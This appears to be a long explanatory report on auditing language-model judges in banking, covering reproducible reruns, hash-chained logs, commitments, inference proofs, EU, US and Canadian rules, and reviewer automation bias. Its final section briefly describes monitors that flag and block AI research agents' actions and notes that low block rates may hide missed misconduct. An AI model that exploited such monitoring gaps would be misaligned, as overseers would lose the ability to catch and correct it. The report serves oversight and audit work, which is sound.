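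She therefore reruns each input 20 times unchanged to see whether chance could explain the different verdicts. If it can't, she swaps the tags and runs both inputs again. The records show whether the tag was the only difference between the original evaluations. If the pipeline evaluated the colleague's message a week earlier under rubric 3.1, the rubric may explain the pass, and she has to test the tag and the rubric separately.

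An auditor needs only the record to read it, but either kind of rerun also requires the judge. If the judge is unavailable, she can still rerun the rest of the pipeline by putting the stored reply through the stored version of the parser and applying the threshold again. Both steps are ordinary code, so the result should match the original exactly.

### When a rerun no longer works

Suppliers of hosted models regularly retire old versions, after which the bank can't rerun the original judge. A newer judge may also fail the savings message, which is some evidence that the message is misleading, but this doesn't show whether the tag influenced the original judge. The bank should swap labels on a sample of messages every month while the judge is still available, and store the results with the other records. A bank that runs an open model can keep its own copy of the model and the software that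 served it.

Some changes are harder to notice, such as when an update makes a general model name point to a new version. The bank should therefore request a fixed, dated version wherever the supplier offers one, a practice engineers call pinning. The supplier still controls the servers and surrounding software, so the bank's best check is to rerun a fixed set of messages whenever it changes anything itself, and on a regular schedule in case the supplier makes an unannounced change.

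Ayyagari found that some verdicts change between runs even with pinned judges at temperature zero, so the bank has to decide beforehand how much variation to accept. Suppose the fixed set has 500 messages and about 3% of verdicts, or 15, normally differ between two runs. If each verdict changes independently with that probability, 25 or more would differ in only about 1% of reruns, so 25 is a reasonable point at which to investigate. Known breaches need a separate, tighter limit, because ten of them turning into passes would be serious but could easily leave the total below 25.

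A single disputed verdict needs a similar rule. The bank might count a fail as reproduced if at least 18 of 20 reruns also fail the message. A judge that fails the message 95% of the time would meet that standard in 92% of 20-run tests, and a judge that fails it 60% of the time would meet the standard in 0.4%. The bank has to fix the rule before the reruns, or it could choose whichever standard supports its original decision.

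Sometimes the stored reply is the only remaining record of the judge's evaluation. It is still the best evidence of what the judge produced at the time, provided nobody has edited it since.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

The bank controls its own log, so an auditor may reasonably ask whether someone changed the record after the employee appealed. A hash chain is designed to reveal such changes. The version that Ojewale and colleagues built uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text of any length into 64 letters and digits. Changing a single character of the text gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The chain works as follows:

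1. The first record has no predecessor, so the program gives it the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.
2. The program combines the record with the previous hash, calculates the SHA-256 hash of both together, and stores it with the record.
3. The next record includes that hash in its own calculation, so every hash depends on all the records before it.
4. To check the log, an auditor's program recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

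If someone at the bank changes "yes" to "no" in the reply for message 4127, the record's hash no longer matches. They could recalculate it, but then the next record wouldn't match, so they would also have to recalculate the hashes of the month's remaining 5,873 records. An ordinary computer can do that almost instantly.

Someone outside the bank therefore needs to hold a copy of the chain's latest hash. Every evening, the bank could send the hash to its external auditor or to a time-stamping service, which records when it arrived. If someone later rewrites the log, its final hash will differ from the outside copy. Without that copy, somebody could delete the last 50 records and leave a shorter chain in which every hash still matches. Ojewale and colleagues mention this kind of external anchoring as an option, but they also write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or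 truncated the log, which is too strong a claim without an outside copy.

The evening hash also can't reveal a change that someone made in the afternoon, because it shows only that the records existed in that form by the time the witness received it. Sending a hash every hour would leave less time for tampering.

### Committing to a text without revealing it

The bank may want to prove that it fixed something in advance without showing it to anyone yet. It might want to show a regulator next year that it didn't rewrite the test set after seeing how the new judge performed, but publishing the set now could let the supplier train on it. A commitment solves this problem. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing hosted models, gives the usual formula:

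c = Hash(m || r)

Here m is the text, r is a long random number, and the two bars mean the program joins them. The bank sends c to a witness and keeps m and r. When it later reveals both, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with c. The bank can't substitute another text (binding), and the witness can't work out the text from c (hiding).

The commitment hides the verdict only because the bank hashes it together with a random number. If the bank hashed only the word "pass" or "fail", the witness could hash both words and see which one matched.

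### What the hashes leave unproved

A matching hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since the witness received the hash. The verdict may still be wrong, and the record may have been false when the bank wrote it. Shergadwala's judges gave inconsistent word counts, and a hash chain would have preserved every false count. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their log shows the order of events but not which event caused another.

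Records that the bank never wrote are another gap, because a message that never reaches the log has no hash to check. In a press release for its own logging framework, VeritasChain Standards Organization lists omitted records among the weaknesses of current logs and promises "mathematical proof" in place of trust, but the auditor still has to compare the log with a source that the pipeline doesn't control, such as the count from the bank's mail server. If the server sent 10,000 messages and the log holds 9,940 records, the bank has to explain the other 60.

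### Proving which model gave the verdict

The model name in the bank's record is only what the supplier reported. A supplier could answer some requests with a cheaper model, and the bank would see only the reply. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that customers can't see or replay these remote runs, and that rerunning the full model to check every answer would cost too much.

Researchers are working on two ways for the supplier to prove what it ran. The first uses secure hardware, a protected part of a chip that runs the model and signs a statement about what it ran. The second uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a customer verify a calculation without seeing the supplier's private model. According to *IMMACULATE*, secure hardware runs at close to normal speed but requires trust in the hardware, while zero-knowledge proofs give stronger guarantees but require much more computation.

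These proofs currently take too much computing time for routine use. *TensorCommitments* reports that existing proof methods need minutes of extra computing for each request to a large model. At two minutes each, proofs for the bank's 10,000 messages would take 333 hours, as long as one person would need to read them all. The paper proposes a faster method. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work by having the supplier commit to the model and the intermediate steps of its calculation, so that the customer's software checks only selected steps. A bank could also ask for proofs on a random sample of messages.

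The rounding differences that make verdicts vary also complicate verification, because the proofs that *IMMACULATE* describes apply to calculations with one exact result. A customer who demands an exact match could accuse an honest supplier of cheating, so a practical test has to allow for small differences while still rejecting a similar but cheaper model.

### Standards for AI logs

Two related standards were close to completion in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The international standard supplies most of the technical content, and the European one connects it to the EU's AI Act. Catalogue entries for the European versions of both give publication dates in May and June 2027.

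The 2025 draft of the international standard lists the possible parts of a log entry: time, source, event type, data and severity level. Organisations must choose which events to log according to risk and explain that choice in their technical documents. They must also justify the precision of their timestamps and any limits they set for privacy, and state what happens if the log runs out of space. This last requirement is sensible because a log that stops without warning when the disk is full looks the same as one from a period with no events.

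However, they don't guarantee that anyone could rebuild a verdict. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the information the draft requires, most of which concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery. A judge that passes a misleading message produces no error code. The bank's pipeline could log every software fault correctly and still discard the prompt.

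CEN's European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This tests the system as a whole, so a judge could pass and still get the savings message wrong. The draft also requires providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep the logs long enough for someone to discover the harm and trace its source. That rule would suit the bank, because a customer who learns of the penalty only when she withdraws her money needs the same protection, even though the bank can refund her.

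### Keeping the input without keeping too much

A fuller record reveals more about customers. The bank's messages may mention debts, illnesses or a recent death in the family, and data-protection rules generally require organisations to keep no more personal information than they need. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata instead of raw text where possible and redacting sensitive content. This is good advice for a general activity log, but an auditor can't rebuild a verdict from metadata.

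The bank can avoid much of the conflict by removing personal details before the judge sees them. If the software replaces the customer's name with "customer" first, the bank can store the judge's exact input without storing the name. Removing the name afterwards is much worse for an audit, because the record would differ from what the judge read, and the name might have changed the verdict. Details that count as evidence have to stay, but the bank can make some of them less specific, for example by recording that the customer is over 70 instead of her date of birth.

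Renting the judge model adds another risk because the supplier also receives the messages. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running the model in secure hardware with extra protection for sensitive inputs. The supplier can then provide tamper-resistant evidence of the calculation while the inputs stay confidential.

The log also contains information about staff. The times in the sample record show that Officer 12 spent six minutes on the message. An auditor could use these times to find officers who confirm every verdict within seconds, but a manager could use them to push careful officers to work faster. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such logs to surveil workers, and want the system to also log who accesses the records.

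Removing a record breaks a hash chain, so the bank keeps personal text out of the chain. It stores each message separately and logs only a commitment to it, which is a hash of the message and a random number. When the time comes to delete the message, the bank deletes the text and the random number, and every hash in the chain still matches. If the hash were made from the message alone, somebody could take one of the bank's standard letters, try different customers' names and see which version gave the stored hash.

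The VeritasChain Standards Organization suggests deleting data by "crypto-shredding", which means encrypting it and later destroying the key. This is useful when copies exist in several backups, because none of them can be read without the key. Each message needs its own key, though. If a bank uses one key for a whole month, it can't delete one customer's message without losing the rest of that month's messages. Once a message's key is destroyed, its verdict can't be rebuilt, so the bank should first check that no appeal or complaint about the message is still open.

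## What laws and financial supervisors require

None of the main laws regulates language-model judges as such. What the bank must record, measure and explain depends mostly on how it uses the verdicts. If it uses them only to block misleading messages, few rules govern the check itself. If a manager also uses them to decide who gets a bonus, the same pipeline can come under laws on AI and data protection.

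### Which uses the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these by purpose, and a judge could fall under several entries:

- Employment: filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, or monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.
- Credit: evaluating a person's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud.
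- Insurance: assessing risk and setting prices for life and health cover.
- Education: evaluating what students have learned, which would include marking their essays.

Checking messages for misleading statements isn't on the list of high-risk uses. But the bank's log shows who sent each message, and a manager might want a monthly ranking of employees by failed messages. If the bank intends the pipeline to produce that ranking, the pipeline becomes high-risk because it is being used to monitor and evaluate workers, even though the judge, rubric and prompt are the same.

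Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, so an automated judge that ranks employees can't qualify. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying systems under this article, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

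The credit entry covers only natural persons, so it wouldn't apply to the Erste Bank prototype when it checks a company's loan application. The entry also makes an exception for fraud detection, and a recital (an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act) adds that systems for detecting fraud in financial services under EU law shouldn't count as high-risk. But the employment entry has no such exception, so a bank that uses a judge to watch its own staff for fraud may not be exempt.

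A bank's triage of money-laundering alerts isn't on the list either, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the pipeline that Torres and colleagues built. A wrong escalation could still lead to a customer losing her account.

The EU AI Act also does not list benchmarking one chatbot against another as a high-risk use. The Act can still affect an AI judge indirectly if the system it tests is high-risk. Annex IV requires that system's provider to document the test procedures and metrics, and to keep test logs and signed reports. If the judge produced the test results, its errors become part of that documentation.

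Most of these duties haven't started. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

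### Logs, accuracy and oversight

If the bank builds the employee-ranking pipeline for its own use, it is both the provider (who develops the system) and the deployer (who uses it), and it has the duties of both even if it rents the model.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article sets no minimum contents for other systems' logs, so it doesn't expressly require the bank to store the prompt.

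Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws can change that period, and financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation already required by financial-services law. Six months would be too short for an employee who appeals after a year, although the employee could argue that a system for evaluating staff needs a longer period.

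Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The provider must state the level and its chosen metrics in the instructions for use. If only 1% of messages break the rule, the provider could declare 95% accuracy for the bank's judge even though 85% of its flags are wrong. The bank should instead declare sensitivity, specificity and the breach rate in the test set.

The same article requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life and to be resilient to errors and inconsistencies. It doesn't prescribe a repeat test, but the bank would find it hard to show consistency without measuring how stable the system's verdicts are.

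Article 13 requires the deployer's instructions to explain known risks, how to interpret the output and how to collect the logs. Where applicable, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups and any technical features that help explain its output. These descriptions could include label swaps and rationale tests, but the Act doesn't name either.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who supervise it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose people with the right training and authority for this role. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

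### What Europeans can ask to have explained

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This article is in a different chapter from the duties on logs and accuracy, so the postponement may not cover it in the same way.

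The bank could tell an employee that the judge flagged 14 of his messages, that his manager read them, and that she reduced his bonus because of three of them. He would understand this explanation and could dispute it. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the bank to test whether the judge's stated reasons produced its verdicts.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies, whether or not a system is on the high-risk list. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

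Adding a person to the process doesn't always avoid the rules on automated decisions. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score in deciding about a contract. By the same logic, a bank whose loan officers approve every recommendation within seconds would struggle to show that the officers made the decisions. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA ruling didn't settle how much the organisation has to explain.

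On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on a customer's right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment. A mobile operator in Austria had refused her a contract after the company Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC, stresses that the company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

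According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the explanation of a credit score must concern the individual's own case, and can include how different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every processing step is not enough. A company can't refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets. It has to show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

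According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the Court also said that if the credit profile Dun & Bradstreet disclosed differs from the one it actually produced, the company has to explain how it arrived at the actual one. This is closer to a requirement of faithfulness than anything in Article 86, because a plausible explanation of a different result isn't enough.

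It is less clear how a bank with a language-model judge would comply. Suppose the judge recommends refusing a personal loan and cites the applicant's short employment history. The bank can accurately describe the data it supplied, the rubric and the threshold, but it can't describe how the model weighed the data. The model's rationale may also omit a factor that affected the recommendation.

The bank can run the case again with a longer employment history, then with the original history and another applicant's name. If the longer history makes no difference but the new name usually reverses the recommendation, an explanation based on employment history would be false. This test is a practical way to find out how different data would have affected the result, though the Court didn't prescribe it. If the applicant went to court, the test would give the bank better evidence than a rationale.

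The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Colorado's new law and the federal rule on loans

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to employment, lending, insurance, housing, education, health care or essential government services. It also covers decisions about pay in these areas.

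An output has a material influence only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending. The law does not cover a tool that only summarises documents for a human reviewer, but it may cover one that adds a recommendation to the summary. An automated judge returns a verdict, so the law will often cover it.

The law excludes advertising and marketing, content moderation, customer-service triage, fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls, so it probably doesn't cover the bank's check for misleading messages. It would be more likely to apply if the bank used the verdicts to cut an employee's pay, because the law protects employees as well as customers.

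When a covered decision goes against someone, the bank has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The bank must also provide a simple way to request the system's name and version and the kinds and sources of personal data used. The person can ask for human review, but the bank must offer it only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable".

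The definition of human review is unusually demanding. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. She must consider the available primary evidence, have access to the "principal factors" behind the system's output, and not default to that output. An officer who read only the automated judge's rationale for refusing a loan wouldn't meet this standard if the application itself was available.

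That phrase seems to mean the factors that actually affected the output, but the law doesn't prescribe a way to check them. The law also lets the bank withhold trade secrets from consumers if it tells them it has done so. The bank's main duty to consumers is therefore to give them an explanation they can understand.

For at least three years after the decision, the bank must keep whatever records it reasonably needs to demonstrate compliance. This period is longer than the EU's minimum, but the duty is less specific about the software. The records may include, for example, version numbers and lists of changes. The text does not expressly require the bank to keep the full prompt or raw reply, and it does not require a measured error rate.

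Suppliers must disclose known limitations and notify their customers of material updates, including changes they should know are likely to affect the output. This would help a bank track changes to its judge. But the duty applies only when the supplier marketed, configured or licensed the system for such decisions. A bank that builds a judge from a general-purpose model may get no notice under this law and should ask for it in the contract.

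Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. Individuals can't sue under it, but they keep their rights under other laws. The attorney general must adopt rules on notices, data correction and human review by 1 January 2027, which could make the duties more precise.

For loans, a notice under federal credit law can satisfy Colorado's notice duty if it contains the necessary information. The federal rule, Regulation B, is stricter about reasons. It entitles a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision, and its official commentary requires those reasons to relate to and accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored.

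Of these rules, this one most clearly requires a faithful explanation. In the loan example, the bank couldn't comply by copying "short employment history" from the rationale if the applicant's name had determined the recommendation. If the bank discovered this, it should also stop using the judge for loans, because the refusal might be unlawful discrimination.

### Bank supervisors disagree about generative models

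For 15 years, US banks tested their statistical models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. A footnote in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover an ordinary language-model judge.

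The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance covers traditional models for this work if they meet its definition of a model. It can therefore cover a conventional model that scores transactions but not the language model that reads the resulting alerts. The decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested are harder to classify. They return probabilities instead of text, but some of them are built on generative models, and it is unclear from the footnote which feature determines whether they are covered.

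Despite the exclusion, banks still need controls when they use a judge. They remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains. The agencies also plan to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

SR 26-2 isn't binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies say that failing to follow it won't by itself lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

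The bank could still use several of its principles to check a judge. "Outcomes analysis" compares a model's output with what really happened, which for the message check means comparing verdicts with expert labels. "Effective challenge" means criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get changes made. Validation normally comes before first use. If the bank can't wait, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

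The guidance also recommends looking at risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions. This applies to a panel of judges, whose members can make the same errors. SR 26-2 sets no acceptable error rate and leaves the thresholds to each bank. It treats documentation mainly as a tool for managing the bank's models and gives customers no right to an explanation.

By contrast, Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. It published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. The supervisor expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, review them before use and monitor them afterwards, with more work for riskier models. A Canadian bank should therefore put its automated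 judge in the same inventory as its credit models. E-23 is also concerned with whether a bank can explain its models well enough for their use, not with proving the cause of each verdict.

### Rules for firms that monitor their own staff

Securities regulators address the same subject through their requirement that firms supervise employees' communications. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, stated in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its existing rules apply to generative AI. It gave the example of a firm that uses such a tool to review electronic correspondence, which is almost exactly what the bank's message check does. FINRA said the firm's procedures should address the model's reliability and accuracy, as well as data privacy and model risk.

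FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check the results for errors and bias. These suggestions are more useful for reconstructing how a pipeline reached a verdict than the AI Act's general duty to log events, but they aren't new legal requirements.

In 2025, the UK's FCA said it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor whether customers get good outcomes. A bank would still be responsible for a misleading savings message that its automated judge had passed, and a monthly breach rate from an untested judge would be weak evidence that customers understood the product.

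IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. It is non-binding and covers everything from older machine learning to AI agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). A law firm's summary on Mondaq sets out its four levels of human involvement:

| Level | When the system's recommendation takes effect |
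|---|---|
| Human-in-control | A person chooses whether and how to use it |
| Human-in-the-loop | Only after a person approves it |
| Human-on-the-loop | Unless a person rejects it |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Without any human involvement |

The pipeline is human-in-the-loop only for the 585 flagged messages, where an officer confirms every flag. Nobody reads the other 9,415, including the ten misleading ones, so the pipeline is human-out-of-the-loop for most messages. The bank would probably describe the whole pipeline as human-in-the-loop because of the officer's role, and a supervisor who accepted that label would overlook the unflagged messages, where missed breaches occur.

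IOSCO also cautions that human overseers may rely too much on AI or be unable to supervise some processes properly. Supervisors can ask whether the overseer knows the system's limits and has the skills to check it. The toolkit's areas of focus include record-keeping, and XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) mentions inventories of AI systems and logs of AI-generated outcomes. The toolkit sets no standard error rate and doesn't require proof that a rationale is faithful.

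### Official guidance on benchmarks

A comparison of two chatbots usually has no legal effect on anyone, so the relevant guidance is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and AI agents, from choosing a benchmark to running it and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

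A companion publication on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. The difference matters to the bank, which wants to know how a chatbot will answer next month's customers, not only the 500 questions in its test. NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a method that often estimates the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. These calculations don't correct for a biased judge, so the bank would still have to compare the judge's scores with expert labels.

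The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) published its own best practices for automated evaluations in July. The document does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, so a benchmarking team could follow it carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion from a small difference in scores. It also excludes adversarial testing and evaluations of AI agents, though many of its practices apply to agents too.

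NIST is also working on a broader framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. It published a draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October (NIST, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026).

### Designing one record for several rules

| Rule and status in October 2026 | Record | Error rate | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses: binding from December 2027 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Provider declares accuracy, no minimum | Clear and meaningful, no faithfulness test |
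| GDPR, automated decisions: in force | Enough to show compliance | No set figure | Procedure and principles actually applied |
| Colorado SB 26-189: due in January 2027 | Proof of compliance, kept for three years | No duty to measure | Plain language, with principal factors for the reviewer |
| US Regulation B, loans: in force | Application records, kept for 25 months for consumer loans | No set figure | Must accurately describe the factors used |
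| US SR 26-2: not enforceable, excludes generative AI | Inventory and documentation | Compare output with outcomes | No individual right |
| Canada E-23: effective May 2027 | Inventory and documentation | Review and monitor | Suited to the model's use |
| IOSCO toolkit: non-binding | Inventories and logs | Test and monitor | Explainable logic, no faithfulness test |
| FINRA statements: existing rules apply | Suggested logs of prompts, outputs and versions | Check reliability and accuracy | No individual right |
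| NIST AI 800-2: voluntary draft | Practices for reporting tests | Practices for analysing results | Outside its main subject |

No rule in the table sets a maximum error rate for a judge or specifically requires a label-swap test, so the bank has to set its own standards.

One full audit record would be simpler to build than a separate log for each rule. The bank would then need a deletion date for each kind of decision, because the GDPR doesn't allow it to keep personal data indefinitely in case they prove useful.

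The bank also has a deadline for explaining its decision. Colorado gives it 30 days after an adverse decision, and Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed loan application. The bank should test the judge's reason before sending the notice, because if it waits until an applicant complains, it may already have given her a false reason.

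## How people rely on model verdicts, and what cue-sensitive ones cost

The compliance officer can correct the judge only if she notices that it is wrong, and people who work with automated advice often miss its errors because of automation bias.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models rely too readily on security software, draws on older research into two mistakes people make with such aids: following wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). In the month with 585 flags, the officer makes an error of commission whenever she confirms one of the 495 false ones. If nobody looks for the ten misleading messages that the judge passed, missing them is an error of omission.

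False alarms can also make people ignore correct flags. When 85% of flags are wrong, an officer may start dismissing them out of habit, including some of the 90 that mark real breaches. Telling her to be more sceptical of the judge would make this worse.

Both problems are partly about attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. An officer who knows the judge's weaknesses well can still miss an error in the 400th message of the month.

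### What experiments show about reviewers

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people on a task close to compliance work. Its 2,784 participants saw greenhouse-gas figures from ten tables in company reports, each attributed to an AI, and decided whether they were correct. The researchers planted four types of error based on mistakes that language models make, and experts supplied the correct answers. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of eight versions of the experiment. A week earlier, participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI, which they had no reason to connect with the task.

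The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that people were less likely to correct a wrong figure when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The bank should therefore check whether the officer's screen makes overturning a flag harder than confirming it. If she can confirm a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, the design encourages her to accept the judge's verdict. Asking for the relevant clause in either case would make the effort more equal.

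Experts may resist wrong advice better than these results suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on realistic work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI carefully. The bank's officer does have a reason, but few experiments test people on a workload as large as 585 messages.

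Whether the judge's rationale would help her is less clear, because none of these results compares compliance officers who saw a rationale with officers who saw only the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* reports that in research on other tasks, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A rationale that quotes clause 7 would let the officer check the savings message in seconds. One that cites an "impersonal tone" gives her nothing to check but may still persuade her because it is fluent.

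*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points to another possibility, well known from research on people who monitor machines. An aid can change how readily they raise an alarm without improving their ability to tell real problems from false ones. Suppose two equally skilled teams review the bank's 585 flags, and only one team sees the rationales:

| | Rationale hidden | Rationale shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real breaches confirmed, out of 90 | 81 | 86 |
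| False flags confirmed, out of 495 | 50 | 99 |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 2.56 | 2.54 |

The last row uses a standard formula:

d′ = z(share of real breaches confirmed) − z(share of false flags confirmed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The rationales made the team that saw them more likely to agree with the judge, but no better at telling breaches from honest messages. That team confirms five more breaches, but also 49 more flags against honest messages, and its d′ is practically the same.

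The bank can run this comparison itself by hiding the rationale on a random half of the flags and checking the officers' decisions in both halves against answers from other experts. It needs those answers because officers can confirm flags that are wrong, so the number of breaches they confirm doesn't show how accurate they are.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) used this order to measure automation bias. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers calculated the share of all AI-assisted assessments in which a correct first answer became wrong after wrong advice.

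Dividing by all cases can make the problem look small. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of 100 slides, and a pathologist who initially judged eight of those 10 correctly switches to the AI's answer on four. The rate would be 4% of all slides, but 50% of the slides where she was right and the AI was wrong. The bank should report both figures.

The pathology study also measured how far people moved toward the AI's estimate:

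reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

A participant who first estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 50% and settles on 45% has a reliance of 15 / (5 + 15), or 0.75. A reliance of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The bank could use this measure if its judge gave severity scores, but it would also need the correct scores, because a reliance of 1 is good when the advice is right.

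The bank has to hide the judge's verdicts and also mix in messages that the judge passed, because an officer who receives only flagged messages knows that the judge failed all of them. At two minutes a message, adding 300 passed messages to the 585 flagged ones would raise her reading time from 19.5 to 29.5 hours a month. She would record her decision, then see the verdict and rationale, and the record would keep her answers from before and after seeing them.

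The extra ten hours would also pay for a check of the passed messages.

### Finding what the judge missed

Reviewers who see only flagged items can't find missed breaches, however careful they are. The same limitation applies to the much larger system described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor the AI agents that work on its own research. One monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and software filters out all but about 50 before a person looks. A second monitor, which checks actions before the agents carry them out, blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. That low rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses a lot. People could tell which only by reading unflagged transcripts.

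The bank's ten missed breaches sit among 9,415 passed messages. Each has a chance of 300/9,415, or 3.2%, of landing in a random check of 300, so the chance that the check finds none of them is:

(1 − 300/9,415)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

The officer would find nothing in 72% of months, and a check that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than it seems. With no breaches in 300 messages, the 95% upper limit on the share of breaches is about 3/300, or 1%, which would be 94 messages. If the judge had passed 94 breaches and caught 90, its sensitivity would be only 49%.

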